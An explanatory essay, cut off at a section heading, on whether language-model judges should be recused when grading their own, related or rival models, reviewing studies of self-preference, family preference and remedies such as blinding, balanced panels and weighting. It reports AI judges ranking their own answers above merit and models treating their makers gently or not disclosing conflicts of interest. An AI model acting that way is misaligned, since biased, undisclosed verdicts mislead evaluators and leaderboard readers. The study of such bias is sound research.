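# Should AI judges be recused when they evaluate rival or related models?

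## AI judges, conflicts of interest and the case for recusal

An AI judge is a language model used to score, rank or compare model outputs. Human assessors need training, coordination and time, while a model returns its verdicts almost immediately. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) lists this speed among the main reasons AI judges have spread so quickly in the testing of search systems. The companies that build the judges also build many of the models being judged, so a judge often evaluates its own answers, those of a related model from the same company, or those of a competitor's model. A human referee in that position would often have to recuse themselves, or stand aside. It is less clear whether an AI judge should do the same, partly because a model has no personal income at stake.

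### How an AI judge works

The evaluator writes a prompt for the judge that contains the user's question, one or more answers, and instructions on what to value. The models that wrote the answers are called the candidates. A typical template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the judge as an expert evaluator and instructs it to reason step by step before giving a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. For factual questions, the evaluator may add a reference answer for comparison.

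Judging takes three common forms, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists as pointwise, pairwise and listwise. Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. Model A says in two sentences that it can, if the cook cools it quickly and later reheats it until it steams. Model B gives a friendly page of advice but leaves out the cooling. Model C says no. A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, say 8, 6 and 2. A pairwise judge sees A and B side by side and picks A. A listwise judge sees all three and ranks them A, B, C. Evaluators can also turn one form into another, as *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes, by sorting the scores or by comparing every pair and counting wins.

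The judging format affects what we can learn about fairness from a verdict. A pointwise judge can raise one answer's score without changing the others. In a pairwise comparison, favoring one answer always disadvantages the other, so a single verdict for A over B cannot show whether the judge overrated A or underrated B.

AI judges' verdicts also vary for reasons unrelated to who wrote the answers, which makes bias towards related models or against rivals harder to detect. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four groups of freely downloadable models compare pairs of answers twice, once in each order. In 55.4% of cases, the winner changed with the order. The researchers counted those reversals as ties, which cancels the effect of position but also discards any real preference in those pairs. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), one judge changed its verdict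 on 16.2% of repeated items even with its randomness set to zero.

### Why judges meet relatives and rivals

AI judges are used to rank models, train them and test their safety. Ranking is the most visible use. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, for example, uses AI judges for several of the tests behind its public league table of models, where a wrong verdict misinforms readers. In training, verdicts can determine which answers are rewarded. One of the judges in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) is a Claude model that grades a student model's answers on five levels, and the training procedure rewards only answers at the top two. Developers also use verdicts to choose which examples a model should learn from. Wrong verdicts in either case affect what the next model learns. In safety testing, the judge decides whether a model refused a dangerous request, complied, or did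 something in between.

In all three, evaluators want the most capable judge available, and the most capable models are also the ones most worth testing. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar overlap to the habit of using the most advanced models both to write training data and to grade the results. Leaderboards make the overlap almost unavoidable. When Artificial Analysis introduced GDPval-AA, a test of office work, it had Google's Gemini 3 Pro alone pick the winners among documents by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and others, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

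A model family here means the models from one developer that share a line of development, such as two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen. Lineage means descent from another model, either by further training that model or by training a new one on its outputs. A model can have an ancestor from another firm, as when a company builds on a competitor's downloadable model, and a rule based on company names would miss that link. Li and colleagues expect descendants to inherit their ancestors' preferences and style, and family members to share preferences because they share architecture and much of their training data.

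Developers often keep a model's lineage secret, so Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, looked for dependence between models in their mistakes. Most questions have only one right answer, so even independent models agree when they are correct. But they should rarely fail the same easy question, and when they do, they should rarely pick the same wrong option. Among 18 models from six families, the researchers found significantly more of these shared errors than the difficulty of the questions explains. When judges' errors are correlated in this way, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

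### Conflicts of interest and five ways to handle them

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), written for American medicine, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the role, such as a patient's welfare for a doctor or a correct verdict for an AI judge. Secondary interests include money, advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, students and colleagues. By this definition, a conflict exists even if the secondary interest never influences a judgment.

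The legal definition is narrower. According to Rodwin's *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018), a person has a conflict of interest only if they have a duty to serve someone or perform a role, and incentives or divided loyalties that encourage them to breach that duty. Rodwin warns that if intellectual leanings count too, every source of bias becomes a conflict of interest and the concept loses its use. The warning also applies to AI judges, since a judge that overrates long answers is biased but doesn't have a conflict of interest for that reason.

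An evaluator whose judge has a tie to a candidate can respond in five ways.

Recusal means that a judge withdraws from a case or is removed by rule. For panels of AI judges, Dietz and colleagues propose taking a majority vote that excludes any judge sharing lineage with the system under test. Other evaluators choose a judge that won't need to be recused. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of political bias, used Claude as its main judge and tested no other model from Claude's developer, Anthropic. The researchers then rescored every pair of responses with a judge from a different family to check whether their findings depended on the first judge.

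Blinding keeps the same judge but hides who wrote the output. It is meant to prevent the label effect, which is the change in a verdict when the judge is told, truly or falsely, who the author is.

Disclosing a judge's conflict of interest does not change the verdict, and it leaves readers to discount the result themselves. For example, *Beyond Leaderboards* recommends that comparisons between vendors use a judge from a different family than the model under test, but discloses that the judge in its own chatbot test came from the same family as one of the compared models.

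A balanced panel is meant to make the judges' possible biases offset one another. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes panels of one Claude, one GPT and one Gemini model for AA-Briefcase, its test of long business projects. The stated aim is to reduce bias toward submissions from a judge's own model or family. But only one judge from the panel decides each check or comparison, so a Claude judge can still rule on a Claude submission, and the biases can offset one another only across many verdicts.

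Statistical correction estimates the lean and adjusts for it. Kuai and colleagues give each judge a weight proportional to

q^κ · exp(−η₁R − η₂T)

where q is the judge's measured competence, R its average dependence on the other judges, and T its dependence on the candidate. The constants κ, η₁ and η₂ set how strongly each of these counts. A capable judge that tends to make the candidate's mistakes keeps a voice, but a quieter one. Used to check whether answers were right, the weighted panel was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority vote. Seen this way, recusal is the extreme case in which the evaluator sets a judge's weight to zero without estimating anything.

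### Do the human reasons apply to a model?

According to the National Academies, human institutions exclude conflicted judges to keep bias out of the judgment and to sustain public confidence. Exclusion sustains confidence by removing conditions that would lead a reasonable outsider to suspect bias, whether or not there is any. Institutions do not investigate a judge's motives, because outsiders can rarely establish them and a serious attempt would be intrusive. They also do not wait to see whether the decision was sound, because many of the people affected cannot tell, and those who can may find out only after the damage is done.

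A model does not have pay, promotion or reputation at stake in its verdict the way a human judge can. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that the apparent impartiality of current models may depend on this lack of lasting stakes, and that it could weaken as models become agents with persistent memory and long-term objectives. The essay also cautions that an objective is not necessarily an interest.

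A judge can be biased without having a stake in the outcome, though. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* offers a simple account of how this could happen. To grade an answer, a judge implicitly answers the question itself and compares the two. Two copies of one model tend to reach the same answer, right or wrong, so they tend to mark each other correct, as would one person who answered and graded on separate occasions.

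There is also some evidence that models show something like loyalty, the other half of Rodwin's definition. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker's controversies more gently than other companies' controversies. The researchers found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale where 0 means no partiality to the maker and 1 means total partiality, xAI's models scored 0.15. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that Claude models gave a lower probability of an AI crash when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the company was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such tilt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. These results concern how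 models talk about companies, not how they grade answers, but they make it hard to assume that a model is neutral about its maker just because it earns no salary.

So the first reason for recusal also applies to AI judges, though the concern is error rather than temptation. The argument against looking at individual cases applies less well, because an evaluator can run a model thousands of times, swap the names on the answers, or give the same answers to a different judge without invading anyone's privacy. That weakens the case for excluding a model on suspicion alone but does not remove it, because a test covers one version of a judge on one kind of task, and developers replace versions often. Asking a judge whether it is biased is no substitute for testing it, and a system that relied on judges to recuse themselves would miss most cases. Betley and colleagues found that most models they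 tested never mentioned any bias when giving career advice that involved their own maker. Claude Fable 5 was the exception, often noting a possible conflict of interest when the job offer came from Anthropic.

The second reason for recusal, public confidence, applies almost as strongly to AI judges. Most readers of a leaderboard cannot rerun it, and many close calls between good answers have no verdict that everyone would accept. The company behind the judge also has revenue at stake, so if its staff choose its own model to grade its products, they have an ordinary human conflict of interest, even if the model is impartial.

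### The argument for recusal

The case for excluding AI judges from conflicted cases rests on four premises:

1. Judges give their own kind favour that is not earned, or deny rivals their due.
2. The bias is large enough to change decisions.
3. Cheaper safeguards, such as hiding names, do not remove it.
4. Exclusion costs less than it saves.

The first premise covers three different faults. Self-preference means that a judge rates its own output higher than the quality warrants. Family preference means that it overrates the output of another model in its family, and rival deprecation means that it underrates a competitor's output. These definitions refer to quality because a strong model that ranks itself first may be right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to separate bias from accurate judgement by using tasks with checkable answers.

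Favouring relatives and marking down rivals also call for opposite remedies. If judges favour their relatives, the evaluator should use a judge from outside the candidate's model family. But a capable outside judge usually comes from a competing developer, which makes it the wrong choice if judges mark down rivals. Equal harshness would cancel out when a judge compares two of its rivals, but not when it scores a single rival on its own.

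How much bias it takes to change a decision depends on how close the models are. A two-point lift can reverse the order of models one point apart if it favors the weaker one, but not of models twenty points apart. The National Academies rate the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do, and one factor they consider is how much discretion the judge has. An AI judge has very little discretion when it checks a number against a reference answer, and a great deal when it decides which report looks more professional.

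The third premise compares recusal with other remedies, and which remedies could work depends on the source of the bias. Hiding the author's name eliminates the bias if the judge is biased only when it knows who the author is. It doesn't help if the judge favors an answer because it would have made the same mistake, so the evaluator then has to ask whether a balanced panel or a statistical correction would work better than recusal.

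The fourth premise concerns the drawbacks of excluding judges, which are easiest to see in studies that have done so. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how 19 models respond to requests about protein design and allowed no judge from the same organisation as any candidate. That ruled out Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and all five Asian developers in the test. The researchers settled on three judges, from Nvidia, Cohere and AI21, and they acknowledge the lack of an Asian judge as a limitation. When they later added a model from Nvidia, they had to replace the panel for that model with two judges, one of them from Meta, whose own model was a candidate in the main test. The law also takes the drawbacks of exclusion into account. Rodwin notes that it sometimes lets a conflicted person carry on where a ban would end something particularly valuable and the people at risk can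 protect themselves, provided they know of the conflict and consent.

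## Self-preference, and how to tell it from merit

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered the same medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, the highest share of any model. But the other seven judges also ranked Opus's answers highest, at about second place on average. Qwen 3.5 122B preferred its own answer in only 30.2% of comparisons, yet it still ranked its answers higher than the other judges did.

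So the share of comparisons that a judge awards to itself, its own-answer win rate, cannot settle whether it is biased. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, explain why with a simple model. They treat a judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus the judge's bias toward it. If δ is how much better the judge's answer is than its opponent's, and b is the judge's bias toward itself, then

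P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, and 1 becomes about 73%. A judge that picks itself 73% of the time might have written better answers and have no bias (δ = 1, b = 0), or have written equally good answers and have a bias of 1. The win rate reveals only the sum. To separate merit from bias, researchers need some other information about quality. They have tried gold verdicts from third parties, questions with checkable answers, pairs of equally good answers, and other judges' opinions of the same answer.

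### Comparing the judge with a gold verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues measure bias with the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. It is the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that a trusted third party gives them:

DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Here E means the average over all questions. The researchers used the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the gold verdict, and tested only models from other families.

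In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B and gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. Llama, judging the same answers, gave Qwen 50.0%. The gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score was negative, even though the gap between the two models' ratings looks like a small self-preference.

The method depends on how accurate the gold judges are. On 100 requests, they preferred a large Llama model to a small one 66% of the time, and human annotators did so 63% of the time. But the judges and annotators agreed on only 74 of the 100 cases, and they would have agreed on about 54 if they had chosen independently at those rates. Averaging cancels some of these errors, but not any preference that all three gold judges share.

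A high DBG score can also result from poor judgment rather than self-preference. A model that cannot distinguish good answers from bad will pick its own about half the time, which is far too often if its answers are nearly always worse. This could explain why the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 percentage points while the 14-billion version scored 2.1, so the gap doesn't establish that small models are more partial to themselves.

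### Questions with checkable answers

An answer key or a test program can replace the gold judges for mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven opponents, and looked at the questions where exactly one answer was correct. They call it legitimate when a model prefers its own correct answer, and harmful when it prefers its own wrong answer over a correct one.

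When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer to a disputed mathematics question, it was right 96.6% of the time. Models that solved more problems were more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three kinds of task. Yet when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it picked its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions.

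These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge and its opponent disagree on 100 questions, and the judge is right on 95. If it picks itself on all 95 and on four of the five it got wrong, then 96% of its votes for itself are legitimate (95 of 99), but its rate of harmful self-preference is 80% (four of five). A better model makes fewer mistakes but picks its own answer in a larger share of those cases. That may hardly matter for a leaderboard, but it matters more for an evaluator who relies on the judge to find that model's remaining errors.

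Even harmful self-preference may not be partiality, because a judge that answered a question wrongly might have favored the same wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

### A baseline for ordinary error

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested that possibility. Their Evaluator Quality Baseline works as follows:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer from another model.
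2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find a third model whose answer to the same question is also worse than the reference answer.
4. Show the judge the third model's answer against the same reference answer, and record the probability that it votes for the third model.
5. Subtract the probability for the third model's answer from the probability for the judge's own, and average the result over all such questions.

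If a judge gives its own wrong answer a 60% chance of winning and another model's wrong answer 55%, only the difference of five percentage points counts as self-preference. A statistical test then checks whether the average difference is above zero.

The researchers reproduced the experiments of four earlier studies, with 37,448 queries in all, and only 51% of the initial findings stayed statistically significant against the baseline. Measured self-preference fell by 89.6% on average. For example, on the data behind its DBG score of 41.7, the tiny Qwen model voted at random, choosing its own losing answers 49.8% of the time and other models' losing answers just as often.

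For news summaries, the self-preference result reversed. In the setup of *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, with GPT-5.2 judging which summary was better, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries a little under half the time and other models' inferior summaries about 20 percentage points more often.

This is the best evidence that earlier work overstated self-preference, but the 89.6% needs careful reading. A judge that chose at random would score 50% on the raw measure, because it would vote for its own wrong answer half the time, and the baseline subtracts all of that. The remainder is more informative, and it is large for some judges. Llama-3.3-70B still favored its own wrong answers by 23 points on the multiple-choice questions, and Qwen2.5-72B by about 20 points both there and in mathematics. A finding that loses statistical significance also doesn't show that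 a judge is fair. Qwen2.5-7B kept an excess of 9.4 points in mathematics, but with only 29 examples the result fell just short of the usual threshold.

One simple remedy might be to have judges reason at length before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they did this. But when Roytburg and colleagues had judges reason step by step and applied their baseline, the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen models favored themselves more.

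The errors that the baseline removes matter for another reason. The baseline tests whether a judge treats its own wrong answer more leniently than someone else's wrong answer *to the same question*, and a judge can pass that test while still inflating its own total. Suppose a judge cannot solve 20 questions out of 100. It accepts half of all wrong answers to those 20, whoever wrote them, and catches every mistake on the other 80. All 20 of its own mistakes are on the questions it cannot solve, so it accepts ten of them. A rival also gets 20 questions wrong, but only eight of them are ones the judge cannot solve, so the judge accepts four of the rival's wrong answers. The judge therefore gives itself six more undeserved points than it gives the rival, even though it applies the same standard to both on every question.

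Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measure that total advantage. They divide the rate at which a judge marks its own failures as passes by the average rate at which it does so for unrelated models. In the example above, the ratio would be 2.5. They use tasks in which a program can check every verdict, such as whether code passes a particular test. On the coding tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and slightly below 1 for Qwen 3 235B. On simple instructions, such as a ban on commas, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

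GPT-5's mistakes might be harder to spot, because a better programmer makes subtler ones. The researchers therefore grouped the coding tasks by how often all 12 judges got them right and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and fell to zero in the easiest. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it remains possible because problems that are hard for GPT-5 in particular may be easy for the other judges. The ratio of 20 overstates the practical problem, because GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on the coding tasks and so rarely passed any model's failures.

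Pombal and colleagues also estimated self-preference on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, using the majority vote of five judges as the standard. After accounting for each model's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11. However, the standard here is again a vote by AI judges.

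### Pairs of equal quality

Where there is no answer key, researchers can look for answers that are about equally good, because a judge that keeps choosing its own answer over an equal one cannot be doing so on merit. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 everyday requests. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. For instance, when asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

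Each judge then compared its own answers with others of equal quality, and the researchers counted a win only if the judge chose its own answer in both orders. The baseline, which they subtracted from this win rate, was how often the judge chose a given answer in both orders when both answers came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

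Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear lean. Some of these models could hardly judge, so Yang and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of answers with a wide gap in quality. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of those, six favored themselves by more than 8 percentage points, four marked themselves down by more than 8, and three fell in between.

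"Equal" is a rough label. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, about twice the margin for calling two answers equal. On cases the researchers had chosen to be difficult, three human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time. If GPT-5 and Gemini slightly overrate Claude's answers, Claude's apparent bias against itself may be accuracy. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every judge favors itself.

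*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) took a similar approach, having several models rewrite 2,245 human-written résumés. When content quality was controlled, most judges strongly preferred their own version to the human one. Results were mixed when judges compared their own version with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favored itself over both GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, while GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference. Only these comparisons between models bear on recusal, because a preference for machine-written over human prose does not help a model against its rivals.

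### One answer, eight judges

Ansari and colleagues compare how different judges rate the same answer. Their 620 questions covered 30 medical specialties and came from practicing US physicians who had submitted them to OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. The eight models were GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, and two Qwen models. Each model answered every question, then judged all eight answers to that question together, in random order and without names. Showing the names in a separate test changed little. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. It also ranked the eight from best to worst, with no ties, and the ranking did not have to follow the scores.

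Their main measure is Answer Rank Bias. For model j's answer to question q, it is

D_jq = [1/(J − 1)] · Σ_{k≠j} r_kqj − r_jqj

where J is the number of judges and r_kqj is the place that judge k gives the answer. In words, it is the average place from the other judges minus the place from the answer's own judge. Suppose Sol puts its own answer second, and the other seven judges put it third, fourth, second, fifth, third, fourth and seventh. Their average is 4, so the bias is 4 − 2 = +2. If every judge puts an excellent answer first, the bias is zero, so a model gets no blame for writing well.

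Across all questions, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), out of a maximum of seven places in a list of eight. All eight judges favored their own answers, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. Correcting for the order of the answers on the page made no difference to the average. The gap depended much less on the medical specialty than on the judge, with specialty averages from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine.

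The table gives the results of Ansari and colleagues for each judge. The average places follow from the win rates and the rank bias.

| Judge | Average place it gives its own answer | Average place the other seven give it | Answer Rank Bias | Own score minus others' average score (0–5 scale) | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
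| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The three measures often disagree. Qwen 3.5 122B loses most of its own comparisons, so its win rate suggests no bias, yet it ranks its answers 0.73 places higher than the other judges do. Terra scores its own answers 0.75 points *lower* than the others score them, yet ranks them 2.22 places higher. This can happen if Terra marks all answers strictly. For example, if it gives its own answer 3.5 and every rival 3, while the other judges give Terra's answer 4.25, it scores itself lower than they do but still ranks itself first. An audit that used only scores would miss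 the self-preference in Terra's rankings.

Answer Rank Bias also can't show a large gap for a model whose answers the other judges already rank highly. They gave Claude Opus 5's answers an average place of 2.0, so its gap could have been at most about 1, whether it was biased or simply right. Its measured gap was 0.97.

A judge's vote for itself can also change the final ranking. Sol's answers rank fourth and Claude Sonnet 5's fifth when all eight judges are counted. The two swap places if each model's own vote is left out of its average. Ansari and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models, which had the two largest gaps, are also the most popular judges in medical AI benchmarking.

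The gap did not come from the five scoring criteria, since it still averaged +1.26 when the judges ranked the answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone. Seven of the eight judges still clearly favored themselves. The exception was Qwen 3.8 27B, which also had the smallest gap with the criteria. The rankings with and without the criteria put the same answer first 87.1% of the time.

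A second experiment replaced single answers with conversations. Each model played the doctor in 200 teaching cases, with a Mistral model playing the patient, and the same eight models ranked the results after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was between +0.53 and +0.62 places, about half the bias for single answers, and did not clearly change with length. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations ranked first after two turns and last after eight. Its own-answer win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its Answer Rank Bias remained positive throughout. The win rate mostly followed the quality of the conversations, as the formula σ(δ + b) predicts.

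### Disagreement is not yet error

A gap between one judge's score and the other seven judges' scores doesn't show who is right. A model may favor the same qualities when it writes an answer as when it judges one. If Sol gives weight to something that physicians also value and the other models miss, its high scores for its own answers are correct. The same gap would appear if the other judges scored a competitor too harshly.

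Physicians could settle this, but Ansari and colleagues had not finished their blinded physician review. Such a review is feasible. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers to the same 620 questions without knowing which tool wrote them. But only Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both studies, so those ratings cannot replace the missing ones.

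The average rating from the other AI judges is a poor substitute for physicians' ratings. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions by AI models, cites a study of real cases in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. In another study it cites, the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and combining the judges helped little.

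Even without physicians, we can calculate how much the judges overrated their own answers on average. Eight answers fill eight places, so in any correct ranking the average place is 4.5 and the average answer beats half of its competitors. The eight judges gave their own answers an average place of about 3.4 and ranked them above competitors in 65% of comparisons. Any one judge could be right about its own answer, but they cannot all be right, because the eight true places must average 4.5. Whatever the true order, they overrated their own answers by about 1.1 places on average. The published figure of 1.22 is slightly higher because each judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the other seven down.

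This argument assumes that a correct order exists, and it does not identify the judges at fault. It also does not prove partiality, since incompetence could produce part of the excess. A judge that ranks at random lifts its own poor answers toward the middle, while a competent judge keeps its own good answers at the top. But the two Qwen models, whose answers were the weakest, had small gaps. Sol put its own answers near the top, whereas random ranking would have left them near the middle, where the other judges put them.

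The text itself may cause self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-preference disappeared under blind evaluation when the judges rated selections instead of generated text. This fits Ansari and colleagues' suggestion that judges respond to familiar style, formatting or ways of reasoning.

The first premise of the case for recusal therefore holds for AI judges as a group, at least when they rank open-ended answers, but not for every judge. Some models mark their own work down, and much of what earlier studies called self-preference was ordinary error on hard questions. An evaluator who knows nothing about a particular judge has reason to be wary of letting it rank its own work. Test results for that judge on the same kind of task are a better guide than general suspicion, and they may reveal a problem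 with a judge whose scores looked modest.

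## Preference for related models

A recusal rule must define which judges count as related to a candidate. It could bar a judge only from evaluating its own answers, or it could also cover other models in the judge's family, models that learned from its outputs, or any model that behaves much like it. Each extension leaves fewer eligible judges, so each needs its own evidence that the relationship distorts verdicts.

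The medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues provide a first estimate of how much judges favor their own model family, because each of the four families supplied two models. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families ranked them (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.31). Judges favored their own answers by about the same amount, 1.22 places. Ansari and colleagues warn that the family figure includes each model's verdict on its own answer, so it does not isolate preference for related models.

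Together, though, the two averages allow a rough estimate of how much a model and its sibling each favor the model's answer. Let a be how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than judges from other families do, and let b be how many places higher its sibling ranks that answer. The family figure is the average of the two, so (a + b)/2 = 1.27. The 1.22 figure compares the model with seven other judges, one of which is the sibling, so a − b/7 = 1.22. Solving gives a ≈ 1.4 and b ≈ 1.2, so on average a sibling favored an answer almost as much as the model that wrote it did. Without physicians' verdicts, this preference could still reflect a shared and correct view of good medicine.

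### Holding the candidate fixed

Awuni and colleagues studied preference for related models separately from self-preference by having no judge grade its own output. They used four families of freely downloadable models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from all six pairs of families, in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 verdicts. A win earns one point, a tie half a point and a loss none. The support P(j, c) is the average number of points that judge family j gives candidate family c.

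The obvious way to check whether the Qwen judge favors Qwen is to compare its support for Qwen with its support for the other three families. But if Qwen writes the best answers, a fair judge will also give it more support. To see how much this matters, split the support into parts:

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + g_jc

Here b_c is how far the candidate family does better or worse than average across all four judges, and g_jc is the extra support it gets from judge j in particular. Every comparison hands out exactly one point, so each judge's support averages 0.5 over the four candidates. Whatever a judge gives its own family above 0.5, the other three families lose between them. For a family f judged by its own kind, the obvious comparison therefore yields

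P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the other three candidates = (4/3)(b_f + g_ff)

The b_f in this formula is plain merit. Awuni and colleagues remove it by holding the candidate fixed and changing the judge:

P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other three judges = (4/3) g_ff

In a grid of supports with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate, the first formula compares values within a row and the second compares values within a column. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other families an average of 0.460, so the row-wise figure is 0.160. But the other three judges also rated Qwen highly, at 0.544 on average, so the column-wise lift is only 0.076. For Yi, the row-wise figure understates the judge's preference instead of overstating it. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the other families an average of 0.501, so the row-wise figure is −0.004, which looks like perfect fairness.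 But the other judges gave Yi only 0.421 on average, so its lift is also 0.076.

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Column-wise lift | 95% interval for the lift | Row-wise figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.050 to 0.102 | 0.160 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.007 to 0.060 | 0.056 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.056 to 0.111 | 0.057 |
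| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.050 to 0.103 | −0.004 |

These results come from Awuni and colleagues, except for the row-wise figures for Llama and Gemma, which follow from the first column. The row-wise figures correlate very strongly with the families' overall strength (0.95), while the lifts correlate with it only weakly and negatively (−0.24).

The lift averages 6.7 percentage points across the four families (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). It was positive in all 72 variations of the analysis but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size. Without the Qwen judge, the average fell to 3.7 points. The 6.7-point lift is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbors in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that also uses an AI judge, although the lift and the gaps measure different things.

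The lift somewhat overstates how far a judge departs from the panel, because it compares that judge with three others that each lean towards a different family. The Qwen judge's excess support for Qwen is 7.6 points when compared with the other three judges, but 5.7 points when compared with the average of all four. Like any pairwise result, the lift cannot show whether a judge overrates its relatives or underrates everyone else.

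To check whether judges gave related models extra support because their answers were better, Awuni and colleagues had researchers label 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. They excluded one of the three annotators for poor quality, and the remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 were usable. In a regression on those pairs, kinship between judge and candidate had a coefficient of 0.370, which means about 45% higher odds of support. Controlling for the human verdicts raised the coefficient slightly, to 0.382, when it should have fallen if better answers explained the extra support. The check is coarse, since the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, and it could miss small differences in quality.

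### Separating kinship from quality and severity

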